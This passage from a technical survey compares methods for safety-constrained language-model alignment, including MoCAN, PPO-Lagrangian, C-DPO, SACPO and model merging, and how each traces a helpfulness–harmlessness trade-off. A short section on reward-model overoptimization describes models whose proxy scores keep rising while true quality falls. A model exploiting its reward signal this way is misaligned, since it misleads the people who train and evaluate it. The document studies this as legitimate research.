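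A single run with adaptive λ found a balance that none of the seven fixed weights matched. The sweep is therefore good evidence that adaptive λ was convenient, but weak evidence that it can reach a better frontier than a well-chosen fixed weight.

### MoCAN: computing λ before training

Huang and colleagues calculate, rather than guess, the λ for a chosen safety margin b over the reference model. The calculation requires no training runs, so each margin needs only one.

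MoCAN finds this λ by minimizing the dual function D(λ) from the previous section, with C set to the reference model's average cost minus b. Samples from the reference model are enough to estimate D. In the paper's example, Alpaca-7B generated 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the reward and cost models released with Beaver-v1 scored them. The procedure then has three stages.

The average cost of the best policy for a trial value of λ can be estimated before that policy is trained. Each stored response gets a weight proportional to exp((r − λc)/β), with the weights for each prompt adding up to one. The weighted average of the responses' costs is the estimate.

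The slope of D at λ is C minus that predicted cost. If the predicted cost is above C, the slope is negative and λ must increase. If it is below C, λ must decrease, but never below zero. Because D is convex, gradient descent finds the minimum. The same stored scores work for any other b or β.

MoCAN uses the final λ to relabel the training pairs and then runs DPO on them, as C-DPO does, but only once.

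The prediction can only reweight responses sampled from the reference model. With β = 0.1, a response that scores half a point higher on r − λc gets about 148 times the weight, so a few of the 128 responses to a prompt can dominate the estimate. The reweighted sample also can't represent a KL divergence above log 128, or about 4.9. A small sample will often miss the safest responses, and the calculation then gives a larger λ to reach the required margin. Consistent with this, Huang and colleagues found that the computed λ was too high with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, especially for large margins, whereas about 600 prompts were enough for a stable result.

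They tested the predictions with eight margins. For each, they computed λ, trained a model with β = 0.1 and measured the costs of its responses to the PKU-SafeRLHF-30K test prompts, with two responses per prompt. Improvement here means the drop in average cost relative to Alpaca-7B.

| λ | Predicted improvement | Measured improvement (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
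| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight predictions fall within the measured interval, although the last is right at the edge. At the other two settings, λ = 0.50 and λ = 0.90, the trained model was slightly safer than predicted. From λ = 1.13 upward, the midpoint of each interval is 0.1 to 0.2 points below the prediction, so the strictest models may fall a little short of their margins. The negative values at λ = 0.10 mean that this model was more harmful than the one it started from, because with so little weight on cost, training optimizes almost entirely for helpfulness.

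This is a good match for a prediction made before any training. But Huang and colleagues used the same cost model for the prediction, the training signal and the measurement, so the test shows only that DPO produced roughly the policy the theory predicted. Another judge might not rate its answers as equally safe. They also don't make the same comparison for reward. They prove that errors in the two scoring models cause only proportionate losses in the objective and the safety margin, but this bound loosens as the trained model moves away from the reference, so the guarantee is weakest for the most heavily altered models.

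### PeCAN: the same calculation without scoring models

PeCAN is for cases where no reward or cost model is available. Its scores come from two DPO models, π_H for helpfulness and π_S for safety. In place of r − λc it uses

β log(π_H(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + λβ log(π_S(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

By the DPO derivation, this differs from r − λc only by terms that depend on the prompt alone, and these don't affect the choice of λ either. The rest follows MoCAN's three stages, except that calculating the margin also requires the reference model's average safety score, which is −β times the KL divergence of the reference model from π_S.

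The weak point is the assumption that the two DPO models have learned the preferences perfectly. Huang and colleagues tested how well each kind of score predicts annotators' choices on test data. Overall, the reward and cost models were better calibrated than the log-probabilities, meaning that their predicted probabilities were closer to how often they were right. A poorly calibrated score overstates or understates how strongly people prefer one response, so the combined score mixes helpfulness and safety in the wrong proportions even if both models usually identify the preferred response.

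### The trade-off plots for MoCAN and PeCAN

When the reward and cost models score the answers, MoCAN's points form a clear trade-off, with a larger λ giving safer but less helpful models. Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4-turbo compare the answers of MoCAN and PeCAN models with those of Alpaca-7B. Both methods again showed a trade-off, and PeCAN did slightly worse than MoCAN. The plotted PeCAN models used β = 0.1. Huang and colleagues also trained PeCAN models with β = 0.025, including one with λ = 3.2, but don't list the full set of λ values.

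The GPT-4-turbo plot also includes Beaver-v1 and several models trained with DPO for helpfulness or safety alone. Huang and colleagues conclude that at any given level of helpfulness, MoCAN was the safest of the methods they compared. That is a comparison between a curve and isolated points, because they swept λ for their own method while PPO-Lagrangian had only one checkpoint. The plot can show that Beaver-v1 was not on the combined frontier, but not where a sweep of PPO-Lagrangian would have landed. (Another group has since rerun both MoCAN and PeCAN.)

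The two axes also use different prompts. The safety comparisons use the evaluation prompts from Safe RLHF, while the helpfulness comparisons use ordinary requests from AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following. A model can refuse every dangerous request without losing anything on the helpfulness axis, so the trade-off in this plot reflects how much safety training changes answers to harmless questions.

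### MODPO and weights that add up to one

Sweeping a fixed weight is also the standard approach when there are more than two objectives. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO) for this setting in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*. They aim to produce a collection of models from which groups with different priorities can choose, rather than one model that meets a safety limit.

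With two objectives, MODPO gives helpfulness a weight of w and harmlessness a weight of 1 − w. It first trains a harmlessness model on the safety preferences. Then, for each w, it trains a language model on the helpfulness preferences, with an additional term for harm. Writing λ = (1 − w)/w, the loss for one pair is

−log σ( β(1 + λ) · [log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))] + λ · [c(x, y_w) − c(x, y_l)] ),

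where y_w is the more helpful response. The additional term changes how the model must account for the annotators' choice. Suppose people prefer y_w for helpfulness 73% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of 1 in reward, but y_w also has a cost 3 points higher. With λ = 1, the cost term contributes 3, so the language model's own term has to settle at −2 for the sum to equal 1. The model learns to make the more helpful response less likely relative to the other one. Unlike C-DPO and MoCAN, MODPO reaches this result without relabeling the data.

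Because the weights add up to one, moving w toward harmlessness raises both λ and the effective KL coefficient. The objective w · r − (1 − w) · c − β · KL equals w times [r − λc − β(1 + λ) · KL]. At w = 0.5, λ is 1 and the effective coefficient is 2β; at w = 0.1, λ is 9 and the coefficient is 10β. MODPO's curve therefore differs from one traced by varying λ with a constant KL coefficient. Its objective does resemble Safe RLHF's, whose effective coefficient is also proportional to 1 + λ. The rising coefficient keeps the safe end of the curve finite. As w approaches zero, the target becomes an ordinary model trained for harmlessness alone. With a constant coefficient, a growing λ would instead push the model toward the least harmful responses it can give, even if they were very unlikely under the reference model.

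For the safety experiments, Zhou and colleagues used 10,000 entries from BeaverTails and compared entire curves instead of single models. They report that, at several values of β, MODPO produced curves at least as good as those from reinforcement learning on the same weighted sum, with about a third of the computation.

Another of their baselines runs DPO on both kinds of preference at once and weights the two losses by w and 1 − w. This averages preference probabilities rather than scores, so it discounts strong judgments about safety. Suppose one response is more helpful than another by 1 point and more harmful by 6. People would prefer it 73% of the time for helpfulness and 0.2% of the time for safety. With equal weights, averaging the losses leads toward a preference of about 37%, while averaging the scores gives −2.5, which corresponds to a preference of only 8%.

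### Choosing the grid

The main difficulty with a fixed-weight sweep is that its points are unevenly spaced along the curve, as the theory predicts. In MoCAN's predictions, raising λ from 0.35 to 0.50 lowers average cost by 1.11, or 7.4 per unit of λ. Raising it from 1.25 to 2.00 lowers average cost by only 0.85, or 1.1 per unit. Based on interpolation between the table's rows, a sweep of eight evenly spaced λ values from 0.1 to 2 would place four points within about 1 of the lowest cost, even though the costs span a range of 6.8.

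The same problem is worse in Safe RLHF's grid. MoCAN started from the same model with the same nominal β, and nearly 90% of its predicted change in cost occurs between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1.25. Only two of the seven Safe RLHF weights, 0.5 and 1, are in that range, and four are at 2 or above. PPO may not respond to λ exactly as predicted, but this spacing would explain why most of the seven models ended up near one extreme or the other.

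Choosing costs instead of weights avoids much of the bunching. A researcher can space the desired values of C evenly and compute a λ for each, as MoCAN does. Without stored samples, a researcher can instead train the two end models first and then keep adding a value of λ in the widest remaining gap. These runs must happen one after another, while those for a fixed grid can happen in parallel.

Values of λ also don't carry over from one paper to another. If a cost model's outputs are twice as large, half the λ produces the same language model. The scale may differ even between rounds of Safe RLHF, because Dai and colleagues added a penalty on large scores to the training of their reward and cost models from the second round on. Such a penalty tends to shrink the outputs, not necessarily by the same factor in both models. The KL coefficient also matters, because the best policy depends on r/β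 and λc/β. The ratio λ/β is 20 in MoCAN's strictest run and 128 in the PeCAN example, but PeCAN's scores come from log-probabilities, so even these ratios aren't on a common scale. Adding a constant to every cost doesn't change a run with fixed λ, but it can change whether the result meets a given threshold.

A rough conversion is to multiply λ by the standard deviation of cost and divide by the standard deviation of reward, both measured among the reference model's responses to the same prompt. Rescaling the reward or cost model doesn't change the result. Two reward models can still rank the same answers differently for helpfulness, so comparing papers requires scoring all the language models with one evaluator.

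The remaining drawback is training time. Huang and colleagues needed about 15 hours on one A6000 graphics card to train each model, so a curve of eight points takes about 120 hours. Dai and colleagues give no training time for Safe RLHF, but Huang and colleagues estimate 40 to 60 hours per run, so a sweep of seven weights would take 280 to 420 hours. Running each one three times to measure the noise would triple these figures, and sweeping β as well would multiply them again. Computing λ in advance reduces the number of wasted runs, but a curve still requires one trained model per point.

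## Tracing a curve by moving the cost threshold

A researcher can cap the trained model's average cost at a threshold C and let training find the weight λ on cost, instead of choosing λ directly. Each threshold gives one point on the curve. With perfect optimization and the same KL penalty, these points lie on the same frontier as those from a sweep over λ, but the researcher decides where along the cost axis they fall. In practice, trained models can miss the threshold by several units of cost.

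### The PPO-Lagrangian loop

PPO-Lagrangian adjusts λ while the model trains. Dai and colleagues repeat five steps:

1. **Sample.** The current model writes two responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. **Score.** The reward model and the cost model score every finished response, and each score takes on half of the KL penalty.
3. **Compute advantages.** Two critics predict the reward and the cost partway through each response. The advantage of a token measures how far the outcome exceeded the prediction, so there is a reward advantage A_r and a cost advantage A_c.
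4. **Update the model.** PPO makes tokens more likely when (A_r − λA_c)/(1 + λ) is high. A supervised loss on ordinary instruction data runs alongside.
5. **Update λ.** The rule is ln λ ← ln λ + α · λ · (average cost − C), where α is a step size and the average cost is a moving average over recent batches.

Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the updates at a steady size. At λ = 1 the two scores count equally, and at λ = 9 cost has 90% of the weight.

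Updating the logarithm of λ keeps λ positive, but it also makes λ change faster when it is large. If cost is 3 points above the threshold and α is 0.04, the value in the second and third rounds of Safe RLHF, one update raises λ by 13% when λ is 1 but by only 1.2% when λ is 0.1.

### What each threshold yields

If the best unconstrained model meets the threshold C, the constraint is slack and λ should fall to zero. In the opening table, the model trained with DPO for helpfulness has an average cost of 12.45. For that setup, thresholds of 13 and 20 should give the same model, so a sweep needs only one of them.

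A slack threshold can still affect the model in a short run. If cost stays 3 points below C and α is 0.04, λ needs about 75 updates to fall from 1 to 0.1. During those updates, training still penalizes the model for harm that the threshold allows.

If the constraint binds, λ should settle where average cost equals C, and the model is then a point on the frontier. This frontier differs slightly from the one for a constant β because Safe RLHF's effective KL coefficient grows with λ.

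If no available model can meet C, λ keeps growing. Starting from λ = 1 with α = 0.04 and a cost stuck 3 points above the threshold, λ passes 2 on the fifth update and 100 on the tenth. By then reward has about 1% of the weight. The division keeps the model's updates from exploding, and the model moves toward the policy that minimizes c + (β/2) · KL. All thresholds below that policy's average cost lead to the same point.

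The useful thresholds lie between the measured cost of a model trained only for safety and that of a model trained only for helpfulness. Training those two models first shows the range of thresholds to use for the other models.

### Why the plot needs measured cost

A trained model may not meet the cost threshold set for it. The moving average lags behind the current model and covers training prompts rather than test prompts. Sampling can also differ between training and evaluation. Dai and colleagues trained on responses sampled at a temperature of 1.2, which makes word choice more random than usual, but plotted reward and cost using greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token.

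The cost model can also change between training and evaluation. In Safe RLHF, each round had its own cost model, while the final comparison used one trained on data from all three rounds. Responses with an average cost of −3 under one model may have a different average under the other. Even with a single cost model, training may push the language model toward responses that the cost model wrongly scores as safe.

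The horizontal axis should therefore show cost on held-out prompts, preferably from a cost model that was not used in training. If it showed the requested threshold instead, the plot would include the extra reward from a model that exceeded its limit but not the extra harm.

### Has anyone swept C for PPO-Lagrangian?

Dai and colleagues did not trace a curve by moving the cost threshold. Their sweep covers seven fixed weights, and their adaptive runs used a threshold of C = 0 in the first round and C = −3 in the second and third.

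Almost everything besides the threshold changed between those three rounds, so they show a model improving with more training and data rather than the trade-off at a given stage. Each round started from the previous round's model, which also became the new reference, and used new preference data, new scoring models and a different mix of prompts. The coefficient on the supervised loss fell from 8 to 2 and then to 1. The last two rounds had the same threshold, yet Beaver-v3's responses have visibly higher rewards than Beaver-v2's and are still mostly harmless. From Alpaca-7B to Beaver-v3, helpfulness and harmlessness both rose, and the share of responses that crowdworkers called harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%.

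The papers on C-DPO and primal-dual DPO don't include a sweep of the cost threshold for PPO-Lagrangian, because both use a released Beaver checkpoint as that baseline instead of training new models. Another group may have published such a sweep for a language model, but the best-known comparisons don't use one.

### C-DPO

C-DPO adjusts λ between rounds of relabeling and DPO training. After each round, Liu and colleagues estimate the new model's average cost and apply

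λ ← λ + α · (average cost − C).

The run started from λ = 0.5 with α = 0.04 and lasted 15 iterations. The changes in λ can be large. A model with an average cost of −9.47, like the one for λ = 1 in the opening table, would lower λ by 0.38 in one update. After several iterations, λ settled near 0.4.

The theory behind C-DPO requires preferences to be random, so that a response that scores slightly higher wins slightly more than half the time. To save computation, Liu and colleagues always pick the response with the higher r − λc. This discards the strength of the preference, so a pair that differs by 0.1 gets the same label as one that differs by 10. When the same response always wins, DPO can also keep lowering its loss by widening the gap between the two responses, and β no longer determines where the gap should stop growing.

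Estimating the cost requires four new responses to each of 1,000 training prompts. These responses are used to adjust λ, but the model never trains on them. Liu and colleagues report a spread of ±16.70 for the λ = 0.4 model. With that spread, the estimate would have a standard error between 0.26 and 0.53, depending on how similar the four responses to each prompt are.

The algorithm returns the checkpoint with the highest reward among those that meet the threshold, even if it isn't the last one. This avoids returning a bad final checkpoint, but it can select a model whose cost estimate was low by chance. In this case, the selected checkpoint also met the threshold of zero on the test prompts, with an average cost of −0.58.

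Liu and colleagues list only one cost threshold, C = 0, so they have no threshold sweep. However, a single run provides the reward and cost of 15 models. These models could serve as candidates for other thresholds, although many have a λ close to 0.4.

### Primal-dual DPO

Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, avoid training separate reward and cost models. They first train a model π_r with DPO on the helpfulness preferences. For a given λ, they then train the final model π on the harmlessness preferences with a loss that simplifies to

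−log σ( (β/λ) · [log(π(y_s|x) / π_r(y_s|x)) − log(π(y_h|x) / π_r(y_h|x))] ),

where y_s is the safer response and y_h the more harmful one. The original reference model cancels out. What remains is ordinary DPO with π_r as the reference and β/λ as the coefficient, which is also the second stage of SACPO. For a fixed λ, the two methods therefore have the same target, and differences in their results must come from the starting weights, the training settings or the choice of λ.

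Primal-dual DPO adds a rule for updating λ. In the theoretical version, annotators label each sampled response safe or unsafe several times. If a share p of the labels are unsafe, the response's estimated cost is log(p/(1 − p)), which is zero when the labels split evenly. The average of these estimates moves λ up or down within a fixed range. After K iterations, the algorithm picks one of its K models at random. Du and colleagues prove that the expected shortfall in penalized value and the violation of the threshold shrink in proportion to 1/√K, apart from errors from limited data and imperfect cost estimates.

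Their experiments use simpler versions, so the guarantee doesn't directly cover the models they tested. One version fixes λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4. The other starts from the λ = 2 model and adjusts λ using Safe RLHF's unified cost model, for only 20 training steps. With this second version, they swept the threshold itself. The first three columns below show their results on PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts. The last column shows the reward from choosing at random between the strictest and loosest models, in the ratio that gives the same average cost.

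| Requested threshold | Measured cost | Average reward | Reward from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −2.47 | −12.34 | – |
| 1.495 | 3.05 | −9.96 | −2.80 |
| 1.5 | 4.54 | −4.26 | −0.23 |
| 1.6 | 5.63 | 1.66 | – |

As expected, looser thresholds gave more harmful and more helpful models, but the measured costs were far from the requested ones. Raising the threshold by 0.2 raised the measured cost by 8.1. Part of the mismatch may come from the scoring, because Du and colleagues trained with one cost model and evaluated with another.

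The two middle models also fall well below the straight line between the outer ones. Choosing randomly between the outer models gives about 7 more points of reward at the same average cost as the 1.495 model, which Du and colleagues chose for its good trade-off. The true frontier can dip below the line in a plot of raw reward, because the plot leaves out the KL term, but incomplete training and noise are more likely causes of a dip this large.

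The jump between thresholds of 1.495 and 1.5 suggests the same thing. With λ near 2 and Safe RLHF's step size of 0.04, a difference of 0.005 in the threshold would by itself change λ by less than 1% over 20 updates. Du and colleagues may have used another step size, but so small a change seems unlikely to cause a 5.7-point difference in reward. Several runs per threshold would show how much of that difference is due to chance.

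### Oscillation and the last checkpoint

In the two-state example, ties between policies made the agent alternate between extremes. Overshooting can produce a similar cycle without ties. When cost is above C, λ keeps rising until the cost is back at C, and by then λ is too high.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) illustrates the problem with a simple game in which one player tries to raise the product of two numbers and the other tries to lower it. If both players take gradient steps at the same time, they spiral away from the solution. With a combined step size of 0.1, their distance from it grows by about 64% in 100 steps. The average of their positions can still approach the solution. Du and colleagues' guarantee likewise applies to an iteration chosen at random from the whole run, although developers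 usually release the model from the last one.

In alignment, the KL penalty damps this cycle, but Li and colleagues show that the damping can be too weak. In their toy problem, a model is allowed to give the more rewarding of two responses at most 30% of the time, the same rate as the reference model. With β = 0.05 and step sizes of 0.6, the plain updates never settled.

That outcome depends on the settings. In a linear approximation around the solution, simultaneous updates also settle if the step size for λ is below about 0.24 or if β is above about 0.13. Updating the model before λ, as PPO-Lagrangian does, also damps the cycle in this approximation. The moving average of cost adds a delay, which tends to have the opposite effect.

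Li and colleagues' remedy is an "optimistic" update, which estimates the next gradient from the last two. In their language-model experiment, the update to λ uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one. If cost was 3 points above the threshold at the last update and is 2 points above it now, λ rises as if the excess were 1 point, so its rise slows before the cost reaches C.

For an unrestricted policy, the last iterate provably converges. The KL divergence from the best policy plus the squared error in λ has an upper bound that shrinks by a constant factor at every step. For a neural network, convergence is guaranteed only to a neighborhood of the best solution, whose size depends on the errors in each update and on the lowest probability the model assigns to any response. This probability is extremely small for responses of hundreds of tokens, so the neighborhood may be very wide.

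Li and colleagues also trained Alpaca-7B with Safe RLHF's reward and cost models. The optimistic version met the safety limit with competitive reward, while the standard version ended up less safe. On test prompts, the optimistic version scored better on both reward and cost. But they deliberately chose step sizes that would make the standard method unstable. Their learning rate for the model was about 5 times Safe RLHF's, and their step size for λ was 0.5 instead of 0.01 to 0.04. The experiment is evidence that optimism makes training more tolerant of large steps, but it doesn't establish that the Beaver models, trained with much smaller steps, ended up off the frontier.

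If a run's last checkpoint is the best model for a slightly wrong λ, it misses the requested threshold but still lies on the frontier, so it can be plotted correctly at its measured cost. If the model has not fully adapted to a changing λ, it may not be the best model for any λ, and then it falls below the frontier. Plotting several late checkpoints from each run would help reveal such cases.

### Changing what the constraint limits

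Three newer methods change the constraint or the way training enforces it, and with it the curve that a sweep produces.

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduces rectified policy optimization (RePO), which applies the limit to each prompt separately and penalizes only the prompts that exceed it. In the earlier example, where half of the prompts have a cost of −10 and the other half +8, RePO penalizes only the second half. Ideally, it would bring the cost of the harmful half down to zero and could let the cost of the very cautious half rise toward zero to gain helpfulness.

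The resulting model might have an average cost near 0, which looks less safe than the original −1 even though no prompt exceeds the limit anymore. No RePO model can lie above the ideal frontier on a plot of penalized value against average cost, because that frontier is defined as the highest value any policy can achieve at each average cost. RePO's advantage appears only on an axis that counts violations, such as the share of prompts with unsafe answers.

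HC-RLHF still constrains the average cost, but requires statistical confidence that the model meets the limit. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) first train the model under a deliberately pessimistic version of the cost constraint. They then test whether an upper confidence bound on its average cost is within the limit. A model can fail this test even if its measured average is within the limit. For example, C-DPO with λ = 0.4 has a measured average cost of −0.58, which meets a limit of C = 0. With one response to each of 2,000 prompts and the spread that Liu and colleagues report, a one-sided 95% upper bound would be about 0.61 higher, at +0.03, and the model would narrowly fail.

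A sweep with HC-RLHF should therefore follow much the same frontier, but each point should have a lower cost than its threshold. More test data narrows this margin. Some thresholds may yield no point because no model passes the test. The guarantee applies to cost as measured by the cost model, on prompts like those in the test.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) introduces CS-RLHF, which replaces the updates to λ with a fixed penalty that applies only to cost above the limit. The reasoning is easiest to see for an average-cost limit. At the threshold C, loosening the limit by one point gains at most λ* points of penalized value, where λ* is the optimal dual variable. If the penalty for each point of excess is greater than λ*, exceeding the limit loses more value than it gains, so the best policy meets the limit exactly.

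A fixed weight on all cost makes the model needlessly cautious if it is too large. Here the penalty applies only to cost above the limit, and any value above λ* has the same ideal solution, so only changing the limit moves the point. Varying the penalty below λ* traces a curve, but its points violate the limit. In training, a very large penalty can still cause problems because its effect switches on and off abruptly as the cost crosses the limit.

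### SafeDPO's hard constraint and its margin

SafeDPO is the strictest method because it allows no unsafe responses. Kim and colleagues derive its rules for editing the data by giving every unsafe response a reward of minus infinity and leaving the other rewards unchanged. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a safe response is then preferred to an unsafe one with probability 1, so SafeDPO swaps the preference label wherever annotators preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. When both responses are unsafe, the difference between their rewards is undefined, so SafeDPO drops the pair.

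Without a cost model, the method doesn't learn how harmful an unsafe response is. Du and colleagues criticize this as an inefficient way to learn about cost.

The margin Δ changes the loss only for pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. For these pairs, the loss goes from −log σ(m) to −log σ(m − Δ), where m is β times the difference between the two responses' log-ratios. In the ideal solution the safe response always wins, so m is infinite and subtracting a finite Δ doesn't change it. The optimum is therefore the same for every Δ.

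Δ matters in practice because real training stops at a finite m. Training pushes the two responses in such a pair apart with a strength proportional to σ(Δ − m). At m = 5, this factor is 0.007 without a margin and 0.993 with Δ = 10, so the margin makes the push about 148 times as strong.

Kim and colleagues trained models with Δ = 0, 2, 5, 10 and 20. Perfect optimization would put all five at the same point on a plot, so any spread between them reflects noise and how far training had gone toward that point when it stopped. The spread doesn't show how much helpfulness is lost under a stricter safety limit, though the results may look like the points of a λ sweep.

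## Tracing a curve with the KL coefficient, merged models or decoding

Sweeping λ or C takes one training run per point. Researchers can also vary the KL coefficient β, or save training time by merging the weights of a few models or choosing among several sampled responses. Most of these settings change both the balance between reward and cost and the distance from the reference model.

### Lowering β at a fixed λ

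The best policy for a given λ and β is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r/β − λc/β). Halving β doubles both terms in the exponent, which moves the policy further from the reference but keeps the weight of c relative to r at λ.

As β falls, the average of r − λc can only rise, but reward and cost need not both improve. Cost falls only if λ exceeds Cov(r, c)/Var(c), the slope of the raw reward curve. With a smaller λ, lowering β raises reward but also allows more harm.

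In the earlier example with a refusal, a careful answer and a full answer, setting λ = 1 and lowering β gives these policies:

| β | Average reward | Average cost | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.23 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | −0.29 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | −0.49 | 1.02 |

All three policies are optimal for their own β, but the last one dominates the other two on a plot of reward against cost. If two groups ran the same algorithm, one with β = 1 and the other with β = 0.1, the second group would seem to have a better method.

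Each policy in the table also has the highest average of r − λc among all policies whose KL from the reference is no larger than its own. If another policy within that KL had a higher average, it would also have a higher penalized value, which contradicts optimality. Each KL budget therefore has its own frontier, and a sweep over β moves from one frontier to another.

### SACPO's second coefficient

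The coefficient β/λ in SACPO's second, safety stage looks like another β, but sweeping it changes λ. The target policy factors into

π_λ(y|x) ∝ [π_ref(y|x) · exp(r/β)] · exp(−c/(β/λ)).

The bracket is the first-stage model, up to a constant for each prompt, and stays the same throughout the sweep, so only the weight on cost changes. Wachi and colleagues used β = 0.1 and second-stage coefficients of 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and 0.01, which correspond to λ = 1, 2, 4 and 10.

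GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of the SFT model. The last three rows come from merging models, a method explained below.

| Model | λ | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 0 | 79.2% | 49.0% |
| β/λ = 0.1 | 1 | 73.1% | 57.2% |
| β/λ = 0.05 | 2 | 72.2% | 69.7% |
| β/λ = 0.025 | 4 | 68.5% | 80.5% |
| β/λ = 0.01 | 10 | 62.7% | 79.3% |
| Merged, q = 0.25 | – | 79.8% | 54.5% |
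| Merged, q = 0.5 | – | 78.7% | 65.1% |
| Merged, q = 0.75 | – | 76.4% | 76.8% |

Up to λ = 4, the models fall along a trade-off curve in the expected order. Raising λ from 4 to 10 lowers the helpfulness win rate by 5.8 points without making the model safer.

Small differences in this table mean little, because the helpfulness test has only 129 prompts and the harmlessness test only 83, which gives each win rate a standard error of up to 4 or 5 points. Wachi and colleagues report much smaller deviations, mostly around one point or less. They got these by having GPT-4 judge the same responses three times, so the deviations reflect the judge's inconsistency but not the variation from the choice of test prompts.

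The sweep takes fairly little compute because every model shares the first stage. Each stage took about an hour on eight A100 graphics cards, so a curve of four points takes about five hours.

The two stages can also use different losses. Wachi and colleagues tried Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single responses marked as desirable or undesirable instead of from pairs. KTO for helpfulness followed by DPO for safety worked well, with win rates of 72.5% and 78.9% at a coefficient of 0.025. With DPO first and KTO for safety, harmlessness never rose above 53.0%. They suspect that KTO is unsuitable for safety training but leave the reasons open. Both combinations have theoretical backing and share an ideal target, but that doesn't guarantee that training will reach it.

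### Does the order of the stages matter?

In theory, the order of the stages doesn't matter, because the two exponential factors can be multiplied in either order. Wachi and colleagues tested this by training for safety first, with a coefficient of 0.01, and then for helpfulness, with the same four coefficients as before. They found broadly comparable performance in both orders.

However, most of the settings in the two sweeps aim at different policies. If s is the coefficient of the second, helpfulness stage, the safety-first target is

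π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r/s − c/0.01).

Here s is the overall KL coefficient and λ equals s/0.01, so changing s changes both the KL coefficient and λ. The two sweeps have the same target at only one pair of settings, 0.01 with helpfulness first and 0.1 with safety first, which both give the exponent r/0.1 − c/0.01. At these settings, the helpfulness-first model won 62.7% of helpfulness comparisons and 79.3% of harmlessness comparisons, and the safety-first model won 67.2% and 80.7%. The paper's results table labels two safety-first rows 0.05, but the second is evidently the 0.1 run. Given the small test sets, these results are compatible with the theory.

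In the rest of the safety-first sweep, a smaller s gives reward more weight, so helpfulness should rise. Instead, the helpfulness win rate stayed at 67.2% as s fell from 0.1 to 0.05, then dropped to 63.8% at 0.025 and 42.8% at 0.01. The last model was less helpful than the SFT model it started from. Wachi and colleagues suggest limits in what the model can represent or errors in optimization as possible explanations. A lower KL coefficient made this model worse on both axes.

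### KL as a hidden third axis

Papers usually report β, which only partly determines how far a model moves from the reference. A model also moves further if it trains for longer or with a higher learning rate, and PPO and DPO can stop at different distances with the same β. Researchers can instead measure the distance as the KL divergence on responses sampled from the trained model. For a two-stage method such as SACPO, the reference should be the original SFT model, because using the first-stage model would leave out the movement during the first stage.

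We should compare two methods at similar measured KL if we want to know which algorithm makes better use of a given amount of change from the reference model. If we are choosing a model for release, each method can use its best β, because users don't care how far a model has moved. But the evaluator must then be reliable for models that far from the reference. Reporting the KL beside each point lets readers make either comparison.

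A reward model is hard to trust as an evaluator because it learns from a limited set of responses. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller "proxy" models on its labels. As they optimized a language model against a proxy, the proxy's score kept rising, while the stand-in's score rose at first and then fell.

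DPO can be over-optimized even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found a similar rise and fall in quality with DPO and related losses. The DPO loss constrains only the difference between the log-ratios of the two recorded responses, so responses outside the dataset can become more probable without anyone having judged them. A curve can therefore keep improving on learned scores after the model's real quality has peaked.

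### Averaging two models

P-SACPO draws intermediate points by averaging the weights of SACPO's first-stage model, θ_r, and of a cautious second-stage model, θ_s:

θ = (1 − q) · θ_r + q · θ_s.

Wachi and colleagues used the λ = 10 model as the cautious end and tried q = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Each extra point needs no training.

The closed-form policy suggests why merging might approximate a λ sweep. If we average the log-probabilities of the two ideal policies, with weights 1 − q and q, and then normalize, we get exactly the ideal policy for λ = 10q. Averaging the models' parameters gives the same result only if log-probabilities change linearly between the two models. If they did, the merged model with q = 0.5 should resemble one trained with λ = 5. But its harmlessness win rate is 65.1%, well below the 80.5% of the model trained with λ = 4, and it is much more helpful than that model. The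 mixing ratio q is therefore a usable control, but 10q is a poor estimate of the corresponding λ.

The merged model with q = 0.75 still dominates the models retrained with λ = 1 and λ = 2. It also beats choosing at random between the two models it was merged from. To match its harmlessness win rate, about 92% of requests would have to go to the cautious model, and the helpfulness win rate would then be 64.1%, compared with 76.4% for the merged model.

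This suggests that the retrained models were not on the best frontier this architecture and data allow. A curve from retraining may therefore overstate how much helpfulness a model must lose to become safer. The margin over the λ = 2 model is small, though, at about five prompts in the helpfulness test and six in the harmlessness test.

"Rewarded soups", which Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead average models that trained separately from the same starting point, one for each objective:

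θ = μ · θ_help + (1 − μ) · θ_safe.

Under the same linear approximation and with the same β for both models, the exponent becomes (μr − (1 − μ)c)/β, which is MODPO's target with w = μ. The soup's effective KL coefficient is larger than β, so it stays closer to the reference than a model trained on the same balance of reward and cost with coefficient β. P-SACPO avoids this because both of its models went through the whole helpfulness stage.

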